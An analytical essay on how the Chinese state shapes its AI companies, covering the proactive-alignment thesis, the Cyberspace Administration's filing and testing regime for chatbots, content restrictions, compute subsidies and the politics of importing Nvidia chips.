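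Johnson sees the crackdown as a campaign to restore the Party's authority wherever private business had grown fast. He says the Party's main lever is its disciplinary commission, which investigates members for corruption and disloyalty. He concludes that Chinese companies are no longer private "in any meaningful sense of the word". The Alibaba and Didi cases don't support so strong a conclusion. Regulators showed they could veto and command when they blocked a listing, removed an app and imposed fines, but both companies went on choosing their own products and managers. Other founders did learn from the penalties how expensive it could be to misjudge the leadership.

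### The symposium and the law of 2025

By early 2025 the economy was weaker, and the leadership wanted private companies to invest. On 17 February Xi Jinping held a symposium with leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma and Liang Wenfeng, whose R1 model had come out four weeks earlier. Xi promised that policy towards private business would not change. He also told the entrepreneurs to "unify thinking and action" with the Party's view of the economy and of China's position in the world.

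On 30 April the legislature passed the Private Economy Promotion Law. It promises private companies equal access to markets and forbids officials to impose fees and fines without a legal basis. It also requires business owners to support the Party's leadership. The law probably helps a company most against a local official who wants money. It is much less useful against the central leadership, which controls the legislature and directs the courts.

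### Proactive alignment

Nye and Sun argue that open coercion has become less necessary because companies now coerce themselves, adjusting their business to state priorities before anyone gives an order. They call this *proactive alignment*. In their account, older platforms such as Alibaba had to change course after the crackdown, while the AI start-ups are "policy-native", built around state priorities from the beginning. The state keeps them aligned by controlling scarce resources, above all computing power, which local governments subsidise for favoured projects.

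The idea has older roots. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, point out that the Party-state has considerable informal control over private firms because many of them succeed by cultivating political connections. Nye and Sun's claim is stronger. They contend that alignment is now the primary objective of these companies and that "profit follows". Their main evidence is the behaviour of three companies:

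- **Alibaba** announced a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI a week after the symposium.
- **DeepSeek** avoided foreign venture capital, released its models under a very permissive licence and gave Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon, early access to its V4 model.
- **Zhipu** moved its training to Huawei chips. It trained GLM-5, released in February 2026, on 100,000 of them.

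### Politics, profit or sanctions?

Each of these choices also has an explanation other than loyalty. Alibaba is unlikely to have prepared a 380-billion-yuan plan in the week after the symposium, and American cloud companies were raising their AI spending at the same time. Alibaba's cloud revenue growth later reached 34%, and managers reported that they could not install servers fast enough to meet orders. Nye and Sun attribute much of the demand to state-linked customers. If they are right, the state was rewarding Alibaba's investment, and following policy made commercial sense.

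The evidence on DeepSeek is mixed. Its parent fund, High-Flyer, spent 1.2 billion yuan in 2019 and 2021 on about 10,000 advanced American processors, which fits a desire for computing power better than a commitment to domestic technology. Nye and Sun have a better argument about the fund's political position. High-Flyer managed more than 100 billion yuan by 2021, when the public and regulators were turning against computerised trading. It announced its move into general AI in April 2023, ten months before stock exchanges suspended the account of a rival fund. Liang may well have wanted a more respectable business, but ChatGPT had appeared five months before the announcement, and companies worldwide were also moving into general AI.

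DeepSeek released models openly before the government promised in March 2026 to support open-source AI. Nye and Sun take this as a sign that the company anticipated government policy. But the government could equally have adopted an approach that had already succeeded. Meta, which was not under pressure from Chinese officials, was also publishing its models' parameters in 2023.

DeepSeek's fundraising is harder to reconcile with the idea that alignment with the state comes first. A founder who mainly wanted to please the state would probably have accommodated the state investor that reportedly could not accept Liang's terms. But senior officials may not have cared about the terms, in which case Liang took little risk.

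American sanctions explain much of what Zhipu did. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. Nye and Sun acknowledge this initial constraint but think the company went further than it had to. Yet they also note that its domestic peers still favoured tools that depend on Nvidia chips. Those peers were under the same Party and the same industrial policy, so the sanctions are the more obvious reason for the difference. The comparison is imperfect because Zhipu also has closer links to state customers than some of its rivals.

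Better evidence would come from choices that go against a company's commercial interest. If a developer not on the Entity List could buy enough Nvidia chips but chose slower or more expensive Chinese ones without a subsidy or an order, neither sanctions nor profit would explain the choice. DeepSeek's behaviour in 2026 suggests the opposite, since it raised more money partly because Nvidia chips had become more expensive. Internal records from before a policy announcement could also show whether managers were discussing customers or officials.

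Open release currently suits both DeepSeek and the government. Another test would come if officials began to worry that open models were helping foreign rivals. If DeepSeek then stopped releasing them before any rule required it, and while its customers still wanted them, the most likely explanation would be that it was anticipating what officials wanted.

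## What must a company do before it may release a model?

A company needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration before it may offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and officials test the model before they approve it. The state can therefore block a public release, and it has considerable influence over how models answer political questions. It has much less control over what a company trains, and the rules exempt models that a company uses only internally.

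### Which models need approval

The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use the model). If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

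The Measures don't define that phrase, and officials seem to read it broadly. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024 and concluded that the phrase covers all typical chatbots and image generators. It may even cover some products meant only for business customers.

There are two procedures. *Filing* is the full procedure and ends with a decision by the national office. *Registration* is a lighter, local procedure for apps that call a model someone has already filed. The table combines the scope of the Interim Measures with consultancy advice from AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*.

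| What the company does | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Trains a model and offers it to the mainland public | Filing |
| Runs or fine-tunes an open-weight model for the mainland public | Filing |
| Builds an app that calls a filed model through an API | Registration |
| Uses a model only for research or inside the company | Neither |
| Serves only users outside the mainland | Neither, under these rules |

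The exemption for research and internal use matters most to a frontier developer because it lets the company train a model of any size, test it and have its own engineers use it for months without filing anything under the Measures.

The Measures regulate services, and publishing a model's weights for download is not obviously a service. Anyone who then runs the model for the Chinese public clearly provides one. If publishing weights is not a service, a developer could do so before its own chatbot had approval. It could also launch abroad while it waited for approval in China, as Bit Wise expected some companies to do, although export controls may limit that.

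Foreign companies face the same rules if they serve the mainland. Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules. Apple has complied, completing a filing in November 2026 that extended its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### From application to approval

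A new chatbot actually needs two filings, as the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain. The algorithm filing dates from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules gave companies until ten working days after launch to submit it, and Bit Wise's sources regarded it as largely a formality. The generative AI filing is much harder and comes before launch. The city of Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an official guide for companies, sets out the steps:

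1. The company contacts the provincial cyberspace office and gets the form.
2. It prepares its documents, including a security assessment, a user agreement, the rules its staff follow when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It tests the model itself and creates accounts for the officials. Some accounts reach the model through the company's extra content filters and others reach it without them.
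4. The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, it tells the company what to fix, and the company changes the documents or the model and applies again.
5. The national office reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment. It then either issues a filing number or sends the company back to the beginning.

Nobody outside the process knows exactly what the officials ask. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the Cyberspace Administration had hired outside agencies to do the testing, but they could not name the agencies. Everyone interviewed expected political and other prohibited content to matter most. They also said the procedures differed between companies and changed within months, so the details from 2024 may be out of date.

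### What the model has to pass

The published tests come from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its introduction lists supporting the filing process among its purposes, so a company that ignored it would be taking a large risk.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", ranging from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to spreading pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of individuals' rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

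| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample | At most 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Filtered training data, read by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
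| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate are in the main text. The other figures are in an appendix of reference methods, so companies probably have a little more flexibility with those.

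Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. Its reviewers accept 930 of 1,000 answers to risky questions and its software accepts 915 of 1,000, both above the 90% minimum. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%, which is above the 95% minimum. But it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 7%, which exceeds the 5% limit, so the model fails. The company must retrain it to refuse no more than 15 of those questions while still refusing at least 285 of the ones it should refuse.

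The test questions that a general chatbot should answer must include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot avoid China altogether. It has to train the model to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way, which is harder than training it to refuse.

Because the pass rates are averages, a model can score well despite a serious weakness in one area. In a bank of 2,000 risky questions, only 50 need to be about inciting people to subvert state power. A model that answered all 50 badly and everything else well would still score about 97.5%. Officials testing the model themselves would almost certainly notice, so their judgement probably matters more than the company's score.

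The 90% rule applies to the model's output before any separate filter changes it. This, along with the officials' unfiltered test accounts, gives companies a strong reason to train the restrictions into the model itself. The restrictions then remain when the company publishes the model's parameters.

### How many services pass, and how long it takes

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services and registrations for another 955 apps and functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Filings have sped up, with 497 in the first ten months of 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gave a total of 748 at the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year. About a quarter of all filings come from Beijing, which had 325 by late October, according to the city news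 site 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

In February 2026, Beijing officials said filing in the city took two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, estimates that talks with officials before the formal application take one to three months. If Beijing's average excludes those talks, the whole process takes about three to five months for a new service.

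A wait that long probably doesn't apply to every new version of a model. If it did, it would seriously handicap the leading companies, which release several versions a year. The standard calls for companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an important upgrade, and the Cyberspace Administration recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026. Some upgrades may be among the 133 new filings from those months, but companies probably released many more under the old filing number.

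Local governments also have an interest in helping companies complete registration. The city of Beijing has opened four free service stations that explain the rules, offer safety testing and check draft applications. A city official said in July 2026 that the stations had greatly shortened the process (千龙网, *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底*, 2026). The city also plans to let the stations handle some registrations themselves.

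Scholars have disagreed about whether these requirements amount to a licence. The law scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, reported that lawyers had seen many companies merely having to register their security assessments with local offices. But Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Sheehan's description fits the evidence better for public chatbots, because officials get access before launch, can demand changes and can keep the service offline for as long as they like.

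It is much harder to tell how often officials use this power. The government publishes successful filings but no refusals, and one of Bit Wise's lawyers doubted that a company could "fail", since it can always adjust the model and try again. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had completed the process. Officials had not necessarily turned the rest away, because 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have wanted to put them online.

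### Labels, inspections and penalties

Supervision continues after approval. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Inspectors can ask for the sources and types of the training data, the labelling rules and an explanation of how the algorithm works. Bit Wise found signs that officials stay in regular contact with companies after launch, much as they do with social media platforms.

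Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content in two ways. Singer and Sheehan describe visible labels, such as a notice that AI made a picture, and hidden ones in the file's metadata. The hidden label can help a platform recognise the content after someone has cropped out the notice. Officials have cracked down on unlabelled false information, according to the February 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, published by the law firm Merits & Tree.

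The Interim Measures set no fines of their own but refer to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws do not specify a penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order the company to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law in force since 1 January 2026 raised its penalties (Wang 2026, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*), so AI companies can face higher penalties if they break the Measures in ways that law already punishes. Zhipu disclosed the risk to investors before its Hong Kong listing, saying it could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant.

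Other companies also help enforce the rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services because they lacked Chinese licences, according to the law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). An app store has a lot to lose and little reason to defend a small developer, so officials don't need to find every offender themselves.

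In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products, according to Merits & Tree's July issue. That is over six times the number of services and apps that had completed either procedure by October. The campaign may have counted very small products, but the figure suggests that many products reach the public without approval or break the rules afterwards. DeepSeek and Alibaba are too prominent to avoid notice in the same way.

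### What the models won't discuss

The approval process is supposed to produce models that keep to the Party's political limits, and outside tests suggest it largely does. Wang summarises several of them, including one from 2025 by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Leading Chinese models refused questions, gave evasive answers or repeated the official position on Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping. Wang gives no refusal rates or comparison with American models, so the strength of this pattern is unclear.

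The restrictions can survive in products that other people build from a Chinese model. Wang cites a case from the China Media Project, a research group, in which developers in Uganda fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-3 to make a chatbot for local languages. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and also softened criticism of the Ugandan government. One would expect the first result if Alibaba had trained the restrictions into the model's parameters. The second is harder to explain, because no Chinese rule requires it. Alibaba's training may have made the model cautious about criticising any government, or the Ugandan developers' own data may have done so.

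Some foreign companies that used a DeepSeek model tried to remove its political bias, with mixed results, and others did not try. Open release therefore extends Chinese content rules to users the Cyberspace Administration cannot regulate. It also weakens the state's control, because anyone with the parameters can retrain the model until the restrictions are gone.

The standard requires companies to filter all their training data, but it accepts a source with up to 5% prohibited material and a filtered set in which reviewers still object to 4%. This is less strict than Wang's claim that companies must keep politically sensitive data out of training altogether. A model trained on a large part of the internet will probably have learned about Tiananmen, but officials can check what it tells users much more easily than what it learned.

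Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials accept imperfect answers because a chatbot replies to one person, whereas a social media post can spread to millions. In their view, a single mistake about Taiwan therefore does little damage to the Party's control of information. That would explain why the state tolerates a 90% pass rate in a field where it is usually strict. Specialist teams from the Cyberspace Administration still audit how often models respond appropriately to sensitive questions.

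### How companies changed the rules

The first draft of the 2023 Measures, from April, would have given the state far more control over training than the final version did. According to *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, it required every source of training data to respect the government's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". Early Chinese models relied on open models such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included sites like Reddit and Wikipedia, so companies would have lost months finding replacements.

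The final text, published only three months later, focused on what the public could see. It no longer required companies to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, as the draft had, but to take "effective measures" to make it more so. A company can meet this requirement by showing that it tried.

Baidu had a direct interest in the change because it had released its Ernie chatbot to a limited group of users a month before the draft came out. But the economic ministries probably wanted much the same thing. The planning agency, the NDRC, signed the final version second, after the Cyberspace Administration, and Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. Baidu's lobbying might have achieved much less during the crackdown of 2020–2022.

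Companies also help to write the technical details. The 41 organisations that drafted the 2025 standard include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, so half of the ten frontier developers took part. The national cybersecurity emergency centre and a research institute of the police ministry also took part. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that some influential technology companies had changed policies while they were still drafts.

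Their success has limits. The ban on content that threatens the Party's rule stayed in every revision, and there is no sign that any company asked to remove it. The 2025 standard partly restored control over training data, now with percentages that companies could meet. Georgetown University's research centre CSET says in a note to its English translation of the standard that it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

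Draft rules for humanlike companion chatbots, issued in December 2025, revived the argument over training data. They would have allowed companies to train these chatbots only on government-approved information, and required them to build emotional profiles of users to spot anyone at risk of self-harm. Analysts told the New York Times that several provisions would be technically difficult to follow. The rules took effect in July 2026, and by October at least one companion service had completed its filing under the general system.

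### How much say over training and capability?

The state can require companies to filter their training data, and it can ask what data they used. The standard also expects companies to treat the safety of a model's answers as a main measure of quality during training, and to combine foreign data "reasonably" with Chinese data. These requirements cost money and may slightly reduce what a model knows, but none of them limits its size, the computing power used to train it or how good it may become at mathematics, programming or research.

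The tests barely cover dangerous abilities. The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention hacking, biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. Officials could classify instructions for a cyberattack as "endangering national security" or as other illegal content. But the tests grade written answers to questions. They do not measure whether a model with access to a computer could break into a network by itself, so a model that is very good at this might still pass every test.

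Scott Singer drew a similar contrast for the New York Times between California's AI law, which makes companies plan for systems that escape human control or cause mass deaths, and Chinese rules, which concentrate on information and data protection. Chinese developers have dealt with some of the larger dangers voluntarily, and sixteen companies published safety commitments around the time DeepSeek released R1. A national AI law could make such commitments legally binding. The government had put off plans for one while China was catching up in AI, but in July 2026 the NDRC called for faster work on it.

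The existing approval system would make such a law easier to implement. Officials already receive accounts to use unreleased models, companies maintain banks of test questions, and the national office can withhold a filing number. Adding a test of hacking ability would require experts and computing power but no new kind of authority. The test would still apply only at public release, so a developer that kept its strongest model for its own researchers would not have to submit it unless the government also removed the exemption for internal use.

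## Who decides how much computing power a developer gets?

China's large developers decide how much compute to pay for, but the US and Chinese governments limit which chips they can buy. The US government forbids Nvidia to sell its newest chips to China. The Chinese government restricts imports of an older chip that the US allows, and in November 2026 about 600,000 of these chips were in Hong Kong because Chinese officials had not approved their entry. The Chinese state also plans data centres and pays for some companies to rent compute, which matters much more to small firms than to Alibaba or ByteDance.

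### How much compute China has, and who holds it

There is no good public figure for the share of China's AI compute that the state owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists each large American owner separately but puts all "Chinese customers" in one group.

Estimates of China's total computing power are better. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up the chips by how Chinese users got them. It measures them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. It excludes H200 chips that Chinese companies had ordered but not received.

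| Where the compute comes from | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

More than a third of this compute is outside China, much of it in South-East Asian data centres that Chinese companies have built or rent. Even if the state owned every AI chip in China, it would hold less than two-thirds of the total. Its actual share is surely much lower, because Alibaba, Tencent and the other platforms own many of those chips.

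Spending forecasts suggest a larger role for the state. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, cites Bank of America's June 2025 forecast that China would invest up to $98 billion in AI that year. The South China Morning Post reported at the time that the bank expected about $56 billion of it to come from the government. *Two Loops* also gives a much lower estimate, under $40 billion, for the main Chinese cloud companies, but that group excludes ByteDance and Huawei. The state may well have paid for half of China's new AI investment in 2025, but these figures don't show how much of that money reached frontier developers.

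ChinaTalk's companion article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates that China needs about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training. It starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raises that by half for likely under-reporting, and scales it up to five large companies, ten mid-sized developers and five state or military-linked bodies, which gives 298 million chip-hours a year. It then assumes that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, so each chip supplies 2,336 hours.

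That is under 5% of the total and probably too low. ByteDance alone was reportedly installing 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, equal to about 90,000 H100s. The companion article also estimates a total of 2.8 million, but this is weak confirmation because the estimate assumes that a fifth of all chips are busy at any moment. The total would be 5.6 million if the true share were 10%, or 1.9 million if it were 30%.

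### State-planned data centres

The NDRC, China's planning agency, launched the "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme in 2022 to move computing from crowded eastern cities to provinces with spare land and cheap electricity. The programme has eight hubs and ten data-centre clusters, according to iiMedia Research's *2026年中国东数西算市场状况及标杆企业分析报告*. The distance adds a short delay to every message, but this hardly matters for a training run that lasts weeks. Western provinces attract companies largely through price. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half.

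Some data centres in state-planned hubs belong to companies rather than the state. Huawei owns one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the ten clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data centre has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Tao (2025) found in *China's AI compute centers* that more than 30 Chinese cities were developing such centres, with technology companies and state-owned enterprises in the lead. The central government had encouraged them to build somewhat ahead of demand.

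Some regions built data centres too far ahead of demand. By December 2023 the NDRC and other departments were promising closer guidance for regions with many empty server racks, according to a policy summary by the market-research site 观研报告网. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by the state think tank CAICT, found that use still varied widely between AI data centres, and singled out those led by local governments and state investment platforms as needing to deliver more value. Hohhot, the city nearest Horinger, still had to improve its utilisation in 2026, according to *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* (2026), an otherwise glowing article in an official newspaper.

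Many of these centres are also too small for frontier developers. CAICT says that training a large general model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, while smaller centres can adapt or run existing models. China had 42 clusters of 10,000 chips at the end of 2025, according to gmt8press's *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026). Ten centres with 1,000 chips each are a poor substitute for one of these clusters, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and slow links between cities would delay the training.

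The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is trying to connect the scattered computing centres through "national computing interconnection nodes". CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026) says users can't find spare compute, direct work to it or use it well. The ministry plans to link the centres, join the links into a network and build a market for compute at the same time. If it works, a company in Shanghai could rent idle chips in Guizhou. The nodes are more like an exchange than a system in which the ministry hands out chips, but they would also give officials a much better record of who has how much computing power.

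### Vouchers beside the companies' own money

A *compute voucher* is a local-government subsidy that pays part or all of a company's bill for rented compute. Nye and Sun describe the two best-known cases. In March 2025 Shenzhen distributed nearly 200 million yuan in "training-power vouchers" to more than 40 AI and robotics firms, an average of under 5 million each, with a maximum of 10 million. In July Shanghai announced 6 billion yuan in compute vouchers, which cover up to 100% of a qualifying firm's compute rental costs, along with 3 billion for using models and 1 billion for data.

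Smaller cities offer similar help. Jiujiang, a river port in Jiangxi province, subsidises compute and electricity and has a 2-billion-yuan industrial fund, according to an article by 张 and 徐 in an official newspaper.

These sums are far smaller than what the largest companies spend. Alibaba plans to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, or about 350 million yuan a day, which is more than Shenzhen's vouchers are worth.

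| Money for compute | Amount (yuan) | Time for Alibaba to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen's training vouchers | Nearly 200 million | 14 hours |
| Shanghai's compute vouchers | 6 billion | 17 days |
| DeepSeek's October 2026 funding round | 105.5 billion | 10 months |
| Three platforms' 2026 order for one Nvidia card | About 240 billion | 23 months |
| Alibaba's plan | 380 billion | 3 years |

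DeepSeek won't spend all of its money on compute, and the card order is at list price. Alibaba appears to be carrying out its plan, having spent about 120 billion yuan in the year to September 2025.

Vouchers can still determine what a small company works on. A start-up with 20 employees and a 5-million-yuan compute bill might choose robotics over online shopping if the city would then pay the whole bill. Nye and Sun note that the fields eligible for vouchers, such as AI chips, robots, brain-computer interfaces and scientific research, match the central leadership's priorities. This inducement is probably quite effective for small companies, but it is much weaker for a developer that needs a 10,000-chip cluster. At October 2026 prices, the largest Shenzhen grant would have covered one server with eight H200 chips, with about 4 million yuan left over.

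### Which chips Beijing lets them buy

The Chinese government wants its AI companies to catch up with their American rivals and to buy Chinese chips. These aims conflict because Nvidia's chips are better for training. Until domestic chips improve, officials have to decide how much AI progress to give up to protect Chinese chipmakers.

In 2025 the Chinese authorities mostly discouraged purchases of foreign chips. In September the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones.

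Nvidia's H200 chip sharpened the conflict. It is older than the company's current Blackwell line but better than anything Chinese companies can buy at home. In January 2026 the US government began considering licences to export it to China case by case, after refusing nearly all of them. A 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours tighter controls, states that Beijing then approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that more than 400,000 chips could follow. Those chips did not follow, and according to *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026), Beijing deliberately kept companies from buying H200s for months.

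In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Feng adds that each had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) put the expected total at under 200,000, less than half of what companies had asked for.

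Deliveries were even smaller. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, although Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Chinese officials wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland. They allowed shipments to Hong Kong, but the city has too few data centres and too little spare power to run the chips, according to now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, which also reported that each purchase needed the NDRC's approval.

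The chips therefore piled up, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, put the stock at about 600,000. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so by ChinaTalk's figures this stock would increase the AI compute inside China by about a third.

This is the clearest example so far of the Chinese state overruling its AI companies. The companies wanted the chips and had the money, and the American government had agreed to the sales. The evidence comes from unnamed sources, and the Chinese ministries didn't comment, but several news organisations reported the same pattern over five months. Officials also gave companies something closer to an order, which was to use Nvidia chips for training and give Chinese chips priority for *inference* (running a finished model to answer users). It isn't clear how officials would check whether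 companies complied.

Despite the veto, companies have obtained Nvidia hardware in other ways. Some H200s arrived through intermediaries, and the price of an eight-chip server tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan. In September, Liu reported in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that the government might allow imports of the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful card for professional computers. The industry ministry had asked companies for their purchase plans and told some that it intended to approve the purchases, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then ordered more than 3 million of the cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

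Officials seem to care more about which chips private companies come to depend on, and about leaving a market for Huawei, than about how much compute the companies have. An order that large would be odd if Beijing's aim were to limit their compute.

### What Washington allows

American rules have shaped what Chinese developers own more than any Chinese programme has. ChinaTalk's count follows the changes:

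- **October 2022:** Washington banned the A100 and faster chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had similar arithmetic speed but slower links between chips.
- **October 2023:** Washington banned those too. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but enough memory to be very good at inference. Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million.
- **April 2025:** H20 sales stopped.
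- **January 2026:** The US opened the H200 to case-by-case licences. Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

In Luong's comparison of the largest publicly known Chinese and American models of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, while Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 33 times as many. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting chips made in China.

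Washington also restricts the machines and memory that China needs to make its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Much of Huawei's existing stock may also rely on dies made in Taiwan. The House committee says TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, made nearly 3 million processor dies for a Chinese design firm that passed them to Huawei. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which use one die each, and 650,000 of the 910C, which use two. Those chips require 1.9 million dies in total, so the diverted dies could in principle account for all of them.

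Chinese companies get around the controls on a large scale in two ways. The first is smuggling, for which Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, well above ChinaTalk's. The second is using banned chips in other countries, which American rules did not prohibit. According to the House committee, Alibaba was reportedly training its newest Qwen models in South-East Asia, and ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia belonged to a project worth more than $2.5 billion. That single site is worth nearly three times as much as Shanghai's voucher programme.

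Chinese companies seem able to do large-scale training abroad, and the reports about Qwen suggest that the arrangement works. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data to and from China, but the heavy traffic in a training run is between chips in the same building. The greater risk is that Congress will require licences for this kind of access, as the committee wants. Chinese developers could then lose much of their best hardware without Beijing having any say.

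### Training on Huawei chips

The specifications of Huawei's 910C are roughly comparable to those of the H100, but training is demanding for any chip. Thousands of chips must work in sync for weeks, and when one fails it can hold up the rest or force the run to restart from an earlier saved copy. Failures matter less in inference, where each one spoils only a few answers. Software is also an obstacle, because most Chinese developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and the alternatives from about a dozen Chinese chipmakers don't work with one another.

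DeepSeek made the best-known failed attempt to train a model on Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the authorities encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips. It tried to train R1's successor on them but could not complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Huawei's for inference and released the model late. If the report is right, official encouragement persuaded a leading developer to try training on the chips but did not make it persist after they failed. A year later, DeepSeek was among the companies that officials said could buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

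Zhipu has done better, though it has had less choice since American sanctions cut it off from Nvidia. It trained GLM-Image, an image model released in January 2026, entirely on Ascend chips with Huawei's software. This is solid evidence that training on Chinese chips can work, but training an image model may be a much smaller job than training a frontier language model.

The more impressive claim, that Zhipu trained GLM-5 on 100,000 Ascend 910B chips, has weaker support. Nye and Sun cite a post by NxCode, a little-known website. If the number were right, one start-up would have a sixth of all the 910Bs in ChinaTalk's count, equal to about a quarter of ChinaTalk's figure for the national training pool. Zhipu may have trained the model on Huawei chips but used far fewer.

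### Does the state have a monopoly?

Nye and Sun argue that the Party-state is "monopolizing critical computational resources", citing the western data centres, the interconnection nodes and the vouchers.

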